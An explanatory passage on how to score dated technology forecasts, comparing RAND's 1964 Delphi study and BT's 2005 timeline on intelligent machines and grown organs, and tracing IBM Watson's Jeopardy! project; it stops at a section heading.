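# Forecasts of computers winning at knowledge games and of lab-grown tissue, and why they missed

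## What a dated technology forecast claims and how its error is measured

Since the 1960s, engineers, doctors, futurists and companies have published forecasts of when machines would answer questions better than people do and when human tissue or organs would be grown outside the body. In January 2011 Watson, an IBM computer, beat two human champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as the project's leader, Ferrucci, recalled in *Building the Watson Team* (2013). But no patient has yet received a whole complex organ grown in a laboratory, such as a heart or a liver. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, wrote in January 2026 that printing a working organ of human size had "to date been impossible".

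Those two outcomes alone cannot show that experts underrate computers and overrate biology. To show a misjudgment, we need the dates that people published beforehand and a consistent way of comparing them with what happened. A milestone is an event that someone names in advance and tries to date, such as a computer's victory over quiz champions.

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to answer thirty clues, arranged in six categories of five, with dollar values that rise down each column. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the rules in detail. Each clue is a statement, and contestants must name what it describes in the form of a question. For example, the correct response to a clue about a chess manoeuvre from the 1500s that involves two pieces of the same colour is "What is castling?" Players must wait until the host has finished reading before they press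 the buzzer, and a player who presses early loses half a second. A right response adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. On a few clues, players must also bet part of their winnings. The game therefore rewards broad knowledge, speed (about three seconds a clue) and good judgment about what one does and does not know. In nearly 2,000 past games that Ferrucci and colleagues analysed, winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. For a computer, the game is a task in question answering, the branch of computing that deals with answering questions in ordinary language directly instead of returning a list of documents.

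Tissue engineering is the attempt to make living tissue that can repair or replace part of the body. Robert Langer and Joseph Vacanti's review *Tissue engineering* (1993) presented it as a new field that applied engineering and biology to the loss of organs and tissue. *Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine* (2022), from the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with a scaffold, a porous support of protein or plastic, and add cells to it, often with growth factors, the molecules that prompt cells to multiply and specialise. In suitable conditions, a tissue develops. Researchers can also strip the cells from a donor organ and grow new tissue on the remaining collagen, or use bioprinting, in which a printer deposits cells and gels layer by layer. Thickness is the main obstacle. According to the review *Additive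 Manufacturing of Engineered Tissue Constructs*, living tissue more than one or two millimetres thick generally needs a working blood supply, or the cells inside it run short of oxygen and nutrients. A thin sheet of skin needs far less vascularisation, the growth of blood vessels through tissue, than a liver does.

### The forms a forecast takes

*Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, from the US National Academies, defines a technology forecast as a prediction about the invention, timing, features, performance or spread of a machine, material or technique. A dated forecast ties one of these to a time. It can take several forms, each of which needs its own check. The examples in the table are invented.

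| Form | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | A computer will win the quiz in 2010 | Compare 2010 with the year of the win |
| Range | It will win between 2005 and 2020 | See whether the year falls inside |
| Median date from a panel | The middle answer of 40 experts is 2012 | Compare 2012 with the year of the win |
| Probability by a deadline | There is a 70 percent chance of a win by 2015 | Compute a Brier score, explained below |
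| Predicted benchmark score | The best system will score 80 percent next June | Compare the two scores |
| Company's promise | Our grown skin will reach patients in 2012 | Look up the date of the first sale or treatment |

A forecast with a wide range of dates, such as a win "between 2005 and 2100", is likely to be right but gives the reader little information. A scorer therefore has to record the width of the range as well as whether the event fell within it.

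A group's median date is the middle answer when each member gives the year by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose that in 1970 seven people answer 1980, 1985, 1990, 1995, 2005, 2020 and "never". The median is 1995. An average can't be calculated because "never" is not a number, which is one practical reason to use medians. The quartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 1985 to 2020. It measures how far the seven disagree, not how unsure each of them is, since all seven could have answered 1995 while thinking that anything from 1975 to 2050 was possible.

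The usual measure of error for a probability with a deadline is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gave 70 percent to an event that then happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on that forecast.

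A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI systems. A forecast of a benchmark score also has a date, but its error is in percentage points instead of years. Converting points into years requires knowing how fast scores were rising.

Company promises need to be treated separately from other forecasts, because a company partly controls the outcome and may gain money or attention by announcing a near date. The National Academies advise forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with an interest in how others interpret it, and a launch date in a press release is a clear example. A missed promise may show that the company misjudged the technology, or that it never believed the date it published.

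None of these forms shows how the forecaster reached the number. The National Academies sort forecasting methods into four families: expert judgement, extrapolation of past trends, models, and scenarios with simulations. Extrapolation needs a measured history, and it works only while the forces behind the trend persist. There is often no such history for something nobody has done yet, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

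### The Delphi method

The best-known way to collect judgement from a group is the Delphi method. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed it in the decades after the Second World War in response to the faults of committees. In an open meeting, a forceful member can sway the others, and people tend to conform.

A Delphi study collects experts' forecasts through questionnaires instead of a meeting. The organisers choose a panel and ask each member separately for an estimate, usually with reasons. They then send every member an anonymous summary of the answers, normally the median and some measure of the spread, and invite revisions. The version Helmer-Hirschberg described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) used four questionnaires, and the organisers asked anyone whose answer fell outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider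 it. The rounds end after a number set in advance, when the panel agrees, or when its answers stop changing. The median of the last round becomes the group's forecast.

Dalkey, in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), reported that in most of RAND's experiments a wide first-round spread of answers narrowed with every round. But Sackman, in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published, pointed out that only the first round yields independent opinions, because panellists' later answers are correlated once they know how the others answered. He called the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He wanted Delphi answers to be tested against outside facts, which he thought very few studies had attempted. Until that was done, he considered the method's accuracy "necessarily suspect".

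Sackman looked at about 150 Delphi studies and conceded that he had suggested, but not proved, that most of their results were unreliable. His complaint about agreement still holds, because a panel can converge on a wrong year as easily as on a right one. A narrow quartile range in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the date is accurate. Many of the old dates have since passed, so the outside check he asked for is now possible.

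### Error in years

The simplest measure of a forecast's error is the year the event happened minus the year the forecaster named, which gives a signed error. If someone forecasts an event for 2000 and it happens in 2005, the error is 2005 − 2000 = +5, so the forecast date was five years too early. If the event had happened in 1997, the error would have been −3, and the forecast date would have been three years too late.

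"Too early" and "too late" describe the date the forecaster named. A forecast is too early if its date passed before the event happened, which means the forecaster overestimated progress, and too late if the event happened before that date, which means the forecaster underestimated it.

If the event in the example has still not happened by 2026, the forecast is at least 26 years too early, but the exact error is not yet known. If it has not happened by 2027, the minimum rises to 27. Leaving such cases out because they lack an exact figure would remove the worst misses from the record, and entering them as exactly 26 would understate the error.

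A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 can be at most ten years too late, because the event cannot come before the forecast was made, but it can be too early by any number of years. One huge miss can therefore make forecasts look too early on average, so the median error or a count of misses in each direction is a safer measure. Positive and negative errors also cancel in an average. Two forecasts that miss by +5 and −5 years have an average signed error of zero, even though the average miss is five years. A fair account needs both the signed average, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, and the unsigned average, which measures the size of the misses.

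How much an error matters also depends on the length of the forecast. A five-year error is half the span of a ten-year forecast but a tenth of a fifty-year one.

Even a small error may owe little to the forecaster's skill. Sackman cited a study by the economist Victor Zarnowitz of eight sets of expert forecasts of US national output between 1953 and 1963. The experts missed by $10 billion on average, while a rule that repeated the previous year's increase missed by $12 billion. Economists can make that comparison because output has a value every year. The first grown kidney happens only once, so it is hard to say what simple rule a forecast of it should be compared with.

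The National Academies argue that the better test of a forecast is whether it led to better decisions, since nobody can know its accuracy in advance. This standard is sensible for whoever commissions a forecast, but it is a poor one for comparing forecasters across sixty years. It requires knowing what people would have decided without the forecast, whereas a predicted date can be checked against what happened.

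### What counts as having happened

This arithmetic requires an agreed year for the event, and people often disagree about the year. The stated test for whether a milestone has been reached is called the resolution criterion. In an invented example, a surgeon predicts in 2000 that laboratory-grown heart valves will be available by 2015. One hospital implants the first in 2012, a regulator approves a product in 2019, and in 2026 most surgeons still use other valves.

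If "available" means a first demonstration, the surgeon was right, with three years to spare. If it means an approved product, the forecast was four years too early. If it means common use, the forecast was at least eleven years too early, and that error is still growing. The surgeon was right in the first case only if "by" sets a deadline. If 2015 was a best estimate of the year of the first implant, it was three years too late.

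The same distinctions apply to real tissues. NIBIB, the institute cited above, reports that US regulators have approved engineered skin and cartilage, but that doctors use them in few patients. Surgeons have implanted engineered bladders and small arteries only in experimental procedures. For organs, size and function also affect whether a forecast has come true. Laboratories grow miniature livers, called organoids, whose cells closely resemble those of real liver tissue. But Qubit's *Miniatűr májat már növesztenek laborban* (2026), based on an interview with the stem-cell biologist Meritxell Huch, reports that the largest her team makes is several hundred thousand times smaller than an adult's liver. Whether a forecast that "scientists will grow a human liver" is right depends on whether such an organoid counts as a liver.

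Even a quiz match, which has a winner and a date, may not settle a forecast. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound and clues that needed spoken instructions from the host, so someone who had forecast a machine that could play the programme exactly as broadcast could fairly say that the match did not settle it. Ferrucci and colleagues also acknowledged that one or two games are too small a sample to measure how well a system answers questions, because bets and luck affect the score.

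Many older forecasts gave no criterion, so whoever scores them has to supply one. The scorer should choose it before seeing the result it gives and use the same one for every forecast of the same milestone.

### Forecasts that are still open

An open forecast is one whose date has not yet come. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's team in the ARPA-H programme aims to have a printed liver ready for first trials in people within five years, around 2031. In 2026 that forecast is neither a success nor a failure, so a score has to leave it out. If the predicted event happens early, however, the forecast closes immediately and its date counts as too late.

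Scoring has to leave out open forecasts, but this can bias the result, and the bias differs between a fast-moving field and a stalled one. Suppose that in 1996 ten experts each give a date for a lab-grown kidney fit for transplant. Four name years between 2000 and 2010, and six name years between 2035 and 2060. By 2026 there is no such kidney. The four near dates have failed and the six distant ones are still open, so every scored forecast was too early. The experts look wildly optimistic, even though their median date, which falls between 2035 and 2060, has not been tested.

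Now suppose the same ten people give the same ten dates for a computer that wins a quiz, and a computer wins in 2011. The win settles every forecast. Four were too early and six were too late by at least 24 years, so this time the experts look like pessimists, even though they gave the same dates for both milestones. A tally of misses in either field should therefore include the number of forecasts still open. Six of the ten kidney dates are still open, so "four out of four too early" describes only the panel members who gave the earliest dates.

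## Two lists that dated both test-passing machines and grown organs: RAND 1964 and BT 2005

A computer scientist's forecast of a quiz-winning machine and a surgeon's forecast of a grown kidney are hard to compare. If one turns out better, the reason may be the field, but it may also be the forecaster, the method or the year of the forecast. Two published lists remove some of these differences, because for each list the same organisers collected dates for intelligent machines and new organs at the same time and in the same way. RAND published the first in 1964, using the Delphi method with a panel of experts. Two futurists at BT, the British telecommunications company, published the second in 2005 without using a panel.

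### How RAND collected its dates

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described an experiment that took about a year and looked ten to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and seven RAND consultants. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the mathematician Richard Hamming. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14). The breakdown has no heading for doctors or biologists, although the panel on scientific breakthroughs had to estimate when new organs, immunisation against disease and control of ageing would arrive.

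Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, members suggested developments that the next fifty years might bring. In the second, each member divided 100 percentage points among several periods for each suggestion, according to when the event was likely to happen. The organisers used these figures to work out the year by which each member gave the event an even chance of happening. In a simplified example, someone who gave 20 percent to the years before 1980, 30 percent to the 1980s and 50 percent to later years or never would reach an even chance at the end of 1989. The panel's answer was the median and quartiles of these years.

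In the third round the organisers put some of the disputed events to the panel again, often reworded. In the fourth they passed on the reasons panellists in the minority had given and asked for dates again. In the later rounds they also asked for the year by which panellists felt 90 percent sure the event would have happened.

The panels were small and their membership kept changing. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round. On the automation panel, 15 percent of participants answered all four questionnaires and 42 percent answered only one. Gordon and Helmer listed this turnover among the faults of their experiment. They also admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that no member could be equally competent on every subject a panel covered. One respondent told them he would rather have one expert's opinion than that of several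 experts mixed with a crowd of guessers.

### The machine that scores above 150

The automation panel's answers on one item show how much a question's wording can matter. In the second questionnaire, the event was computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The answers varied so widely that the upper quartile was "never", meaning about a quarter of the panel did not expect an even chance of it at any date. The phrase sets no test for whether the event has happened. One reader might think of a machine that outperforms every scientist, and another of machines that run governments.

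Gordon and Helmer replaced it in the third round. Members now had to estimate when a machine would be available that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the last round, the organisers added in brackets that to comprehend meant only to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the quartile range narrowed from 40 years to 16 (1984–2000).

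They presented this as an example of what better wording could do, but the revision in the third round substituted a new event. A machine could pass any IQ test and still be far from the most significant intelligence on earth, so the dates before and after that change refer to different events. Only the bracketed explanation clarified an event the panel had already dated. A member who thought comprehension requires a mind could have answered "never" in the third round and 1990 in the fourth without changing any belief about computers.

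Three things besides the changed wording could each have moved a median by five years in the last round. The automation panel returned 15 questionnaires in the third round and 19 in the fourth. The organisers also passed on an argument from members who expected the machine early, that researchers would soon solve problems such as general pattern recognition. Finally, the panel could see the majority's earlier answers, which creates the pressure towards agreement that Sackman later criticised.

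Other repeated items suggest that rewording does not consistently move dates earlier or later. When the science panel first dated "popular use of personality control drugs", the median was 2050. The organisers then specified non-narcotic drugs in widespread and socially accepted use, and the median fell to 2000. In the last round they excluded alcohol and spoke of specific changes in personality, and the median fell to 1983, a move of 67 years in about four months. For the correction of hereditary defects by chemical means, however, the median moved later after the wording was made more precise, from 1993 to 2000, and stayed there. Gordon and Helmer thought that clearer questions might explain some of the narrowing in the ranges. They were less sure what had moved the medians, and they reported no general pattern of success from rewording.

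*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* credits the RAND study and a similar one at TRW, an American engineering company, with giving futures research much of its early momentum. It also proposes judging forecasts that are often wrong by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. Some of the early disagreement over the IQ item was avoidable, because it came from a vague question that the organisers could rewrite. The remaining disagreement should have reflected real doubt about when engineers could build the machine, but a range of 16 years was far too narrow for that doubt.

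### Ranges that widen with distance

It was narrow compared with the other items. Gordon and Helmer plotted the quartile range of each event against its median date and found that, on average, the range was about as wide as the number of years until the median date, with the median about a third of the way along it. For an event with a median *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers therefore ran, on average, from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. An event with a median of 2000 was 36 years away in 1964, so its range would typically be about 24 to 60 years ahead, or 1988 to 2024.

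The panel expected the IQ machine in 1990, which was 26 years away. By the same rule, the range of its forecasts should have run from about 1981 to 2007. The actual range was ten years narrower, so the panel's members agreed unusually closely.

The 90 percent dates are a harsher test than the medians. The panel gave each event only an even chance of happening by its median date, so a missed 90 percent date should be much rarer than a missed median. Gordon and Helmer found that, across the events they plotted, the 90 percent date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. If the IQ machine followed that pattern, the panel was 90 percent sure it would exist by about 2011 (26 × 1.8 = 47 years after 1964).

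Watson, the most famous question-answering computer of 2011, won its match that year without facing picture clues, whereas the 1964 description included questions with diagrams. Watson was only one machine, built for one game, so its limits do not prove that nobody could have met that description. Still, the median forecast, 1990, was almost certainly more than twenty years too early, and the later end of the quartile range, 2000, was also too early.

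The exact size of the error is harder to determine. The language models of the 2020s, AI systems that learn from very large collections of text, can answer printed questions, and many can also interpret diagrams, so they come much closer to the description than Watson did. But a score above 150 is a demanding criterion and hard to check. About one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With a standard deviation of 16, the figure is about one in 1,100, and the RAND item did not name a test. A sample of 2,000 people would include only one or two such scorers to compare with a machine. A language model's training text may also have included published test questions and their answers, in which case a high score could partly reflect memory.

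For these reasons, a careful scorer would want new questions and a test designed for very high scores before naming a year. If that scorer settled on 2025, the error would be 2025 − 1990 = +35 years, which is longer than the forecast's 26-year span. A stricter scorer would get a larger error, and no reasonable reading of the criterion makes the 1990 forecast too late.

### Transplants, artificial organs and regrowth

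The science panel dated three quite different events concerning new organs. Gordon and Helmer charted the events in order of median date, so the neighboring events on the chart limit the possible median year of each one.

"New organs through transplanting or prosthesis" came between new lightweight building materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975). Implanted organs made of plastic and electronic parts came next, between 1975 and 1983. The organisers used these answers to describe a world in 1984 in which transplants and artificial organs were "common practice". The third event, the use of biochemicals to stimulate the growth of new organs and limbs, came much later, between the correction of hereditary defects (2000) and a direct link between brain and computer (2020).

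The 1984 forecast covered transplants, which move an organ from one body to another, and artificial organs, which are manufactured devices. Neither is grown tissue, so the forecast should not count as a success for tissue engineering, whether or not it came true. It is also vague, because Gordon and Helmer did not say which organs they meant or how many operations would make a practice common. It looks about right if kidney transplants and pacemakers are enough, but too early if it requires heart and liver transplants or a mechanical heart that permanently replaces the natural one.

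RAND's own retrospective was more generous. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counted artificial organs among the predictions that had come true because they keep people alive today, but she was writing in 2020 and the forecast was for 1984. She also counted automated language translation as a success, although the science panel had placed it between 1971 and 1975. This kind of check shows that the panel named things that later existed, but it cannot show whether the dates were accurate, because a forecast that is forty years too early passes as easily as an exact one.

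Bauman did measure the error in years for world population. The panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020, so she judged the forecast about 80 years too late. She did not mention the IQ machine.

The RAND item closest to tissue engineering is the biochemical regrowth of organs, by which the panel meant using substances to make the body replace a lost part. The panel's list of breakthroughs did not include growing tissue from cells on a scaffold. Panel members could not date a technique that nobody had suggested in the first questionnaire, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs would miss unexpected breakthroughs.

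The panel also disagreed about regrowth. Before the final round, the organisers reported that the majority thought it might never happen, and quoted a minority who thought it would certainly happen eventually, at least for limbs. The median forecast still fell somewhere between 2000 and 2020.

The simplest criterion for this item is a treatment that makes a patient grow a working replacement for a lost organ or limb. No such treatment exists in 2026, so the median date was at least six years too early if it was 2020 and at least 26 years too early if it was 2000. Some of the panel's more cautious members probably gave dates that have not yet passed, and they may still be right. The rule for quartile ranges would put the later end of the range at 2024 for a median of 2000 and at about 2057 for a median of 2020.

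### BT's list of possible dates

Forty-one years later, the *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) covered an even wider range of subjects, from energy and shopping to robots and medicine, but used none of RAND's procedure. Neild and Pearson, its editors, listed their sources as the preceding BT timeline, the web, magazines, newsletters and "chats with world experts". They did not report how many experts they had spoken to or what each had said. No entry has a probability, a reason or a resolution criterion. Because they drew on the preceding timeline, a date in the 2005 edition may have been carried over without a fresh judgement.

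The BT timeline also had a different purpose. Companies and other groups used it to start workshops, and Neild and Pearson invited readers to decide whether each date was too soon or too late, so it could be useful even if many of its dates were wrong. They were also inconsistent about what the dates meant. In one sentence of the introduction they wrote of what they were "predicting will happen", and in the next they explained that they were only saying the events were possible. Scoring the entries as forecasts is fair if they were predictions, but a little harsh if they were only possibilities.

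BT's futurists, Neild and Pearson, pointed out that neither they nor BT took part in all the research they listed. Their entries, such as the one saying an "AI Entity" would pass an exam, were therefore forecasts rather than company promises of the kind described earlier.

Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland usually take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, with a separate qualification for each subject. The table gives the forecast dates for exams and for grown organs, and the state of each in 2026.

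| Event | Dates given in 2005 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes a GCSE | 2008–2012 | Too early by about ten years |
| AI passes an A level | 2011–2015 | Too early by several years |
| AI gains a degree | 2013–2017 | Too early, by an amount that depends on the test |
| AI gains a master's degree | 2016–2020 | Too early, by an amount that depends on the test |
| AI gains a PhD | 2020s | Open until the end of 2029 |
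| Replacement organs grown from a person's own tissue | 2011–2015 | Too early by at least 11 years for a complex organ |
| Organs printed in layers of cells | 2013–2017 | Too early by at least nine years |

The verdicts on exams use a lenient criterion, which is that a general AI system can pass ordinary papers in a range of subjects. Language models reached roughly that level in the early 2020s. The GCSE forecast was off by about ten years, measured from the last year of its window, and the forecasts for higher-level exams were off by less. A program built for a single subject might have passed one GCSE earlier, and the entry does not rule that out.

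The choice of criterion matters much more for a degree. The test could be whether a machine can answer the written papers, but "gains" a degree suggests that a university admits the machine as a student, assesses all its work and gives it the award. On that reading, the forecast depends on university rules as well as on computers, and the error is still growing because no machine has met the criterion. The date was too early under both criteria.

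Neild and Pearson gave no reasons for the spacing of the exams, but it looks like a human student's progress. The midpoints of the windows fall in 2010 for the GCSE, 2013 for the A level, 2015 for the degree and 2018 for the master's, with the PhD after that. A student needs years between these stages because each course builds on the one before. Once language models could handle questions on many subjects, they did well at several levels of exam within a short time. The error is therefore largest for the easiest exam, the GCSE, which had the earliest date.

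Other entries fit poorly with this ladder. Neild and Pearson expected chatbots that 95 percent of people could not tell from a human in 2006–2010, before a machine could pass a GCSE. They expected AI teachers to get better results than most human teachers in 2013–2017, the same period in which an AI would earn a degree. Each date may have sounded plausible on its own, but nobody seems to have checked the dates against each other. Members of a Delphi panel at least see the whole list and can object.

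The organ entries have a similar problem with criteria. Someone who counts the experimental engineered bladders could say that doctors have already grown a replacement organ from a patient's tissue. If the entry means a heart, liver or kidney, its window closed in 2015 without a success. The entry for printed organs is more clear-cut, because its window closed in 2017 without a working printed organ of human size.

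### Errors in both fields

The width of BT's windows also differs from the pattern RAND found. Neild and Pearson used five-year windows for everything up to 2020, then whole decades. An exam due in 2010 got the same five-year window as a printed organ due in 2015, although the organ was twice as far away. On RAND's average, the middle half of a panel's answers would have covered about five years for an event in 2010 and about ten for one in 2015. A BT window is not a quartile range, and nobody knows how confident its editors were in it. Still, a reader who took the windows literally would have thought the organ date was as precise as the exam date.

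Wider date ranges would have helped only a little. RAND's rule turns a forecast of five years into a range of about three to eight years, so the range for the GCSE would have ended in about 2013 and the range for the printed organ in about 2022.

Both lists gave dates that were too early for both kinds of milestone, which counts against the idea that experts have always underrated computers. But a handful of entries from lists of dozens or hundreds can't show how accurate either list was as a whole. They also don't show that a panel forecasts no better than two editors working from magazines, because RAND's panels looked further ahead and their machine was to take an IQ test rather than a GCSE.

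The two lists differ on which field would move first. RAND's panels put the high-scoring machine at 1990 and the regrowth of organs at 2000 or later. Different panels gave those dates, and both dates were wrong, but the order was right. Neild and Pearson put the A level and organs from a patient's own tissue in one five-year period, and the degree and the printed organ in the next. Computers began passing exams at these levels in the early 2020s, and researchers have still not grown or printed a heart for a patient.

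## IBM's Watson and the forecasts of a computer win on Jeopardy!

Watson's winning match ended on January 14, 2011, at an IBM laboratory in New York State, and was televised a month later. Hardly anyone seems to have named a year for such a win, which would have made a forecast easy to score, before April 27, 2009, when, according to Ferrucci and colleagues, IBM unveiled the project.

### What researchers had written down

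The closest thing to a published forecast is a research plan by Burger, Cardie and colleagues (2003), *Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering*, which set goals for question-answering programs for each year from 2001 to 2005. Its 19 authors came from universities, companies and US government bodies, including one from IBM. They tied the goals to TREC, an annual US evaluation in which programs search a large collection of news articles for answers. In 2001, programs were to combine facts from several documents and recognise when the collection held no answer. By 2003, they were to write and justify their own answers. By 2005, they were to handle expert questions, such as how likely the US central bank was to raise interest rates at its next meeting.

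These were targets for a testing programme. Burger and colleagues called the plan "very ambitious" and expected that others might scale it back. As forecasts, the later goals were much too early. IBM's program, PIQUANT, ranked among the top three to five systems in TREC but answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and those questions were far simpler than the one about interest rates.

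None of the plan's yearly goals involved a quiz show. The plan mentioned "trivia-like" factual questions only as a starting point for studying what makes a question hard.

A later planning document, *Towards the Open Advancement of Question Answering Systems* (Ferrucci, Nyberg and colleagues, 2009), came out of a February 2008 meeting where researchers from IBM and several universities discussed why progress in the field was slow. It proposed five test problems, one of which was to win a series of *Jeopardy!*-style games against a real or simulated champion. It set a limit of about five seconds per answer for this problem and rated its difficulty on eight scales, from breadth of subjects to complexity of language. It gave no date for a win, even though IBM's team had by then been working towards one for over a year.

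An outsider who read that report would have found reasons for doubt. After years of tuning, the best programs answered 70 percent of simple TREC questions correctly, but their scores tended to drop sharply when the organisers introduced a new kind of question.

Most of the evidence that experts thought a win impossible comes from after the event. Ferrucci recalled that executives had offered the project around IBM for several years and that "most people didn't think it was possible." He did not name the doubters or say whether they meant impossible within five years or impossible altogether. People tend to remember more doubt about a project once it has succeeded, and doubt makes the success more impressive. His recollection is good evidence that colleagues were reluctant, but it includes no predicted date to compare with the actual win in 2011.

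### How IBM judged that it could be done

The idea dates from 2004, when the contestant Ken Jennings won 74 games in a row. The Computing Community Consortium (2011), a US body that promotes computing research, reported from a talk by Ferrucci that an IBM vice-president noticed how many people were watching Jennings and wondered whether a computer could compete. IBM was looking for a successor to Deep Blue, its 1990s chess computer. The proposal circulated among the company's divisions for a couple of years before it reached Ferrucci, who recalled being the only person willing to take it on.

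The researchers who refused the project did not necessarily expect it to fail. Ferrucci described many of IBM's computer scientists as more comfortable with small projects that led to regular papers. A researcher could think a win fairly likely and still not want to spend four years on a project that might end in public defeat.

Ferrucci's group concluded after a feasibility study at the end of 2006 that IBM could reach the goal in three to five years. The group gave three reasons: methods of mechanical reasoning had improved, computers had become powerful enough, and a lot of partly organised data was now available. The point about computing power was strong. A reader of computer scientist Aaronson's blog (2011) worked out that Watson's hardware could perform about 80 trillion operations a second, whereas the fastest supercomputer of November 2000 managed 4.9 trillion. Another reader doubted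 that Watson needed so much power and thought Wikipedia had made more difference.

The team also tested what existing software could do. *Could Watson Have Been Defeated by Homebrew?*, an extract from the journalist Stephen Baker's book *Final Jeopardy*, describes two opposite fears that Ferrucci had in early 2007. One was that the machine would fail in public. The other was that the task would prove easy, and that somebody working alone in a garage with free software would win before IBM did.

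To check the second possibility, Ferrucci gave a new recruit, James Fan, 500 old clues and one month to build a *Jeopardy!* program by himself. Fan took shortcuts that the real machine could not use, such as typing clues into Google and seeing which Wikipedia page came up first. For a clue that mentioned the story "A Hunger Artist" and Max Brod, that page was about Franz Kafka, the correct answer. This method worked once or twice in ten attempts. Fan added other features but ran out of time to build a measure of confidence, so his program had no way to separate good answers from guesses.

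In March 2007 the team compared Fan's program with PIQUANT, which four people had spent six years developing. Fan's program did almost as well on several measures, and both were far below the standard of human players. The result removed the fear of a rival in a garage. It also showed that six years of work on TREC questions had given IBM little advantage at *Jeopardy!*

Baker wrote that PIQUANT answered 30 percent of the clues correctly, while Ferrucci and colleagues reported 13 percent on 500 randomly chosen clues. Both report that it got 47 percent right on the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, so they probably describe the same trial. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the team that ran the test and matches their published curve.

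The documents PIQUANT searched contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, so a lack of information did not cause its low score. OpenEphyra, a program developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also did poorly on *Jeopardy!*. It answered 45 percent of one year's TREC questions with the help of a web search, but less than 15 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues. The team spent only about four weeks adapting PIQUANT and even less effort on OpenEphyra, so their *Jeopardy!* scores do not show the best either program could have done.

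The estimate of three to five years, counted from the end of 2006, put a win between the end of 2009 and the end of 2011. Watson won about four years after the study, close to the middle of that range. This is the most accurate forecast in this history, but Ferrucci reported it after the win, and IBM could choose when to hold the match. If the project had failed, the estimate might never have become public. It is also unclear whether the trial informed the estimate, because Baker dates the trial to February and March 2007, after the feasibility study, while IBM's slides label the baseline December 2006.

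One IBM target date did appear in print before the contest. In April 2009 a company spokesman told Scientific American, for *IBM readies supercomputer to face off against Jeopardy! contestants*, that IBM hoped to hold practice matches that year and the final contest in 2010. The contest ended two weeks into 2011. IBM's target was for staging a match, which is easier to meet than a forecast of winning one.

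### The chart that guided the work

A quiz player has to know when to stay silent, so a single accuracy figure was not enough to guide the project. Ferrucci and colleagues plotted precision, the percentage of attempted clues that a player gets right, against the percentage of clues the player attempts.

A program appears on the chart as a curve. The program gives each answer a confidence score, and the team can set the minimum score at which it responds. With a high minimum, it attempts few clues and gets most of them right if the confidence scores are reliable. As the minimum falls, it attempts more clues and usually makes more mistakes. At the right-hand edge of the chart, it attempts every clue, so its precision there is its overall accuracy.

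The curve's shape shows how well the program's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Two programs might each answer 40 of 100 clues correctly when they attempt all of them. If the first has perfect confidence scores and attempts only its best 50, those include all 40 right answers, and its precision is 40/50, or 80 percent. If the second program's scores are meaningless, any 50 clues it attempts will include about 20 right answers, and its precision stays at about 40 percent however few it attempts. The first program could win money on the show, while the second would lose it.

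Each point represents the human winner of one past game that the team had analysed. The team called the cluster of points the "Winners Cloud". Jennings's games lie to the right of its centre. In his winning run he answered 62 percent of the clues on average and got 92 percent of those right. The team judged that a machine would need to answer about 70 percent of clues, in about three seconds each, and get more than 80 percent of those right.

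The table puts the published figures together. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Player | Share of clues answered | Precision | Right answers per 100 clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% | 2 |
| PIQUANT, answering everything | 100% | 13% | 13 |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% | 49 |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% | 60 |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% | 34–48 |
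| Jennings in his winning run | 62% | 92% | 57 |

The figures for people and machines are not fully comparable. A human winner's share includes only the clues that person buzzed in on first, and the winner probably knew the answers to many others. Watson's share comes from tests without opponents. Its 60 right answers against Jennings's 57 therefore do not show that it could answer more clues than he could.

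The two Watson rows show how much the machine improved after it was already fairly good. At the end of 2008 it gave 49 right and 21 wrong answers per 100 clues. In 2010 it gave about 60 right and 10 wrong. If every clue were worth the same amount, its winnings would have risen from the value of 28 clues to about 49, an increase of three quarters. About half of that gain came from more right answers and half from fewer wrong ones.

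IBM's slides, by Ferrucci and colleagues, show a curve for each of eight versions between December 2007 and November 2010. The team first tried adding published methods to a standard program, which had little effect, and didn't settle on a new design, called DeepQA, until the last quarter of 2007. Progress was then steady but had slowed by 2010, because the remaining mistakes were either very hard to fix or affected only a few clues each.

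### From a clue to a press of the buzzer

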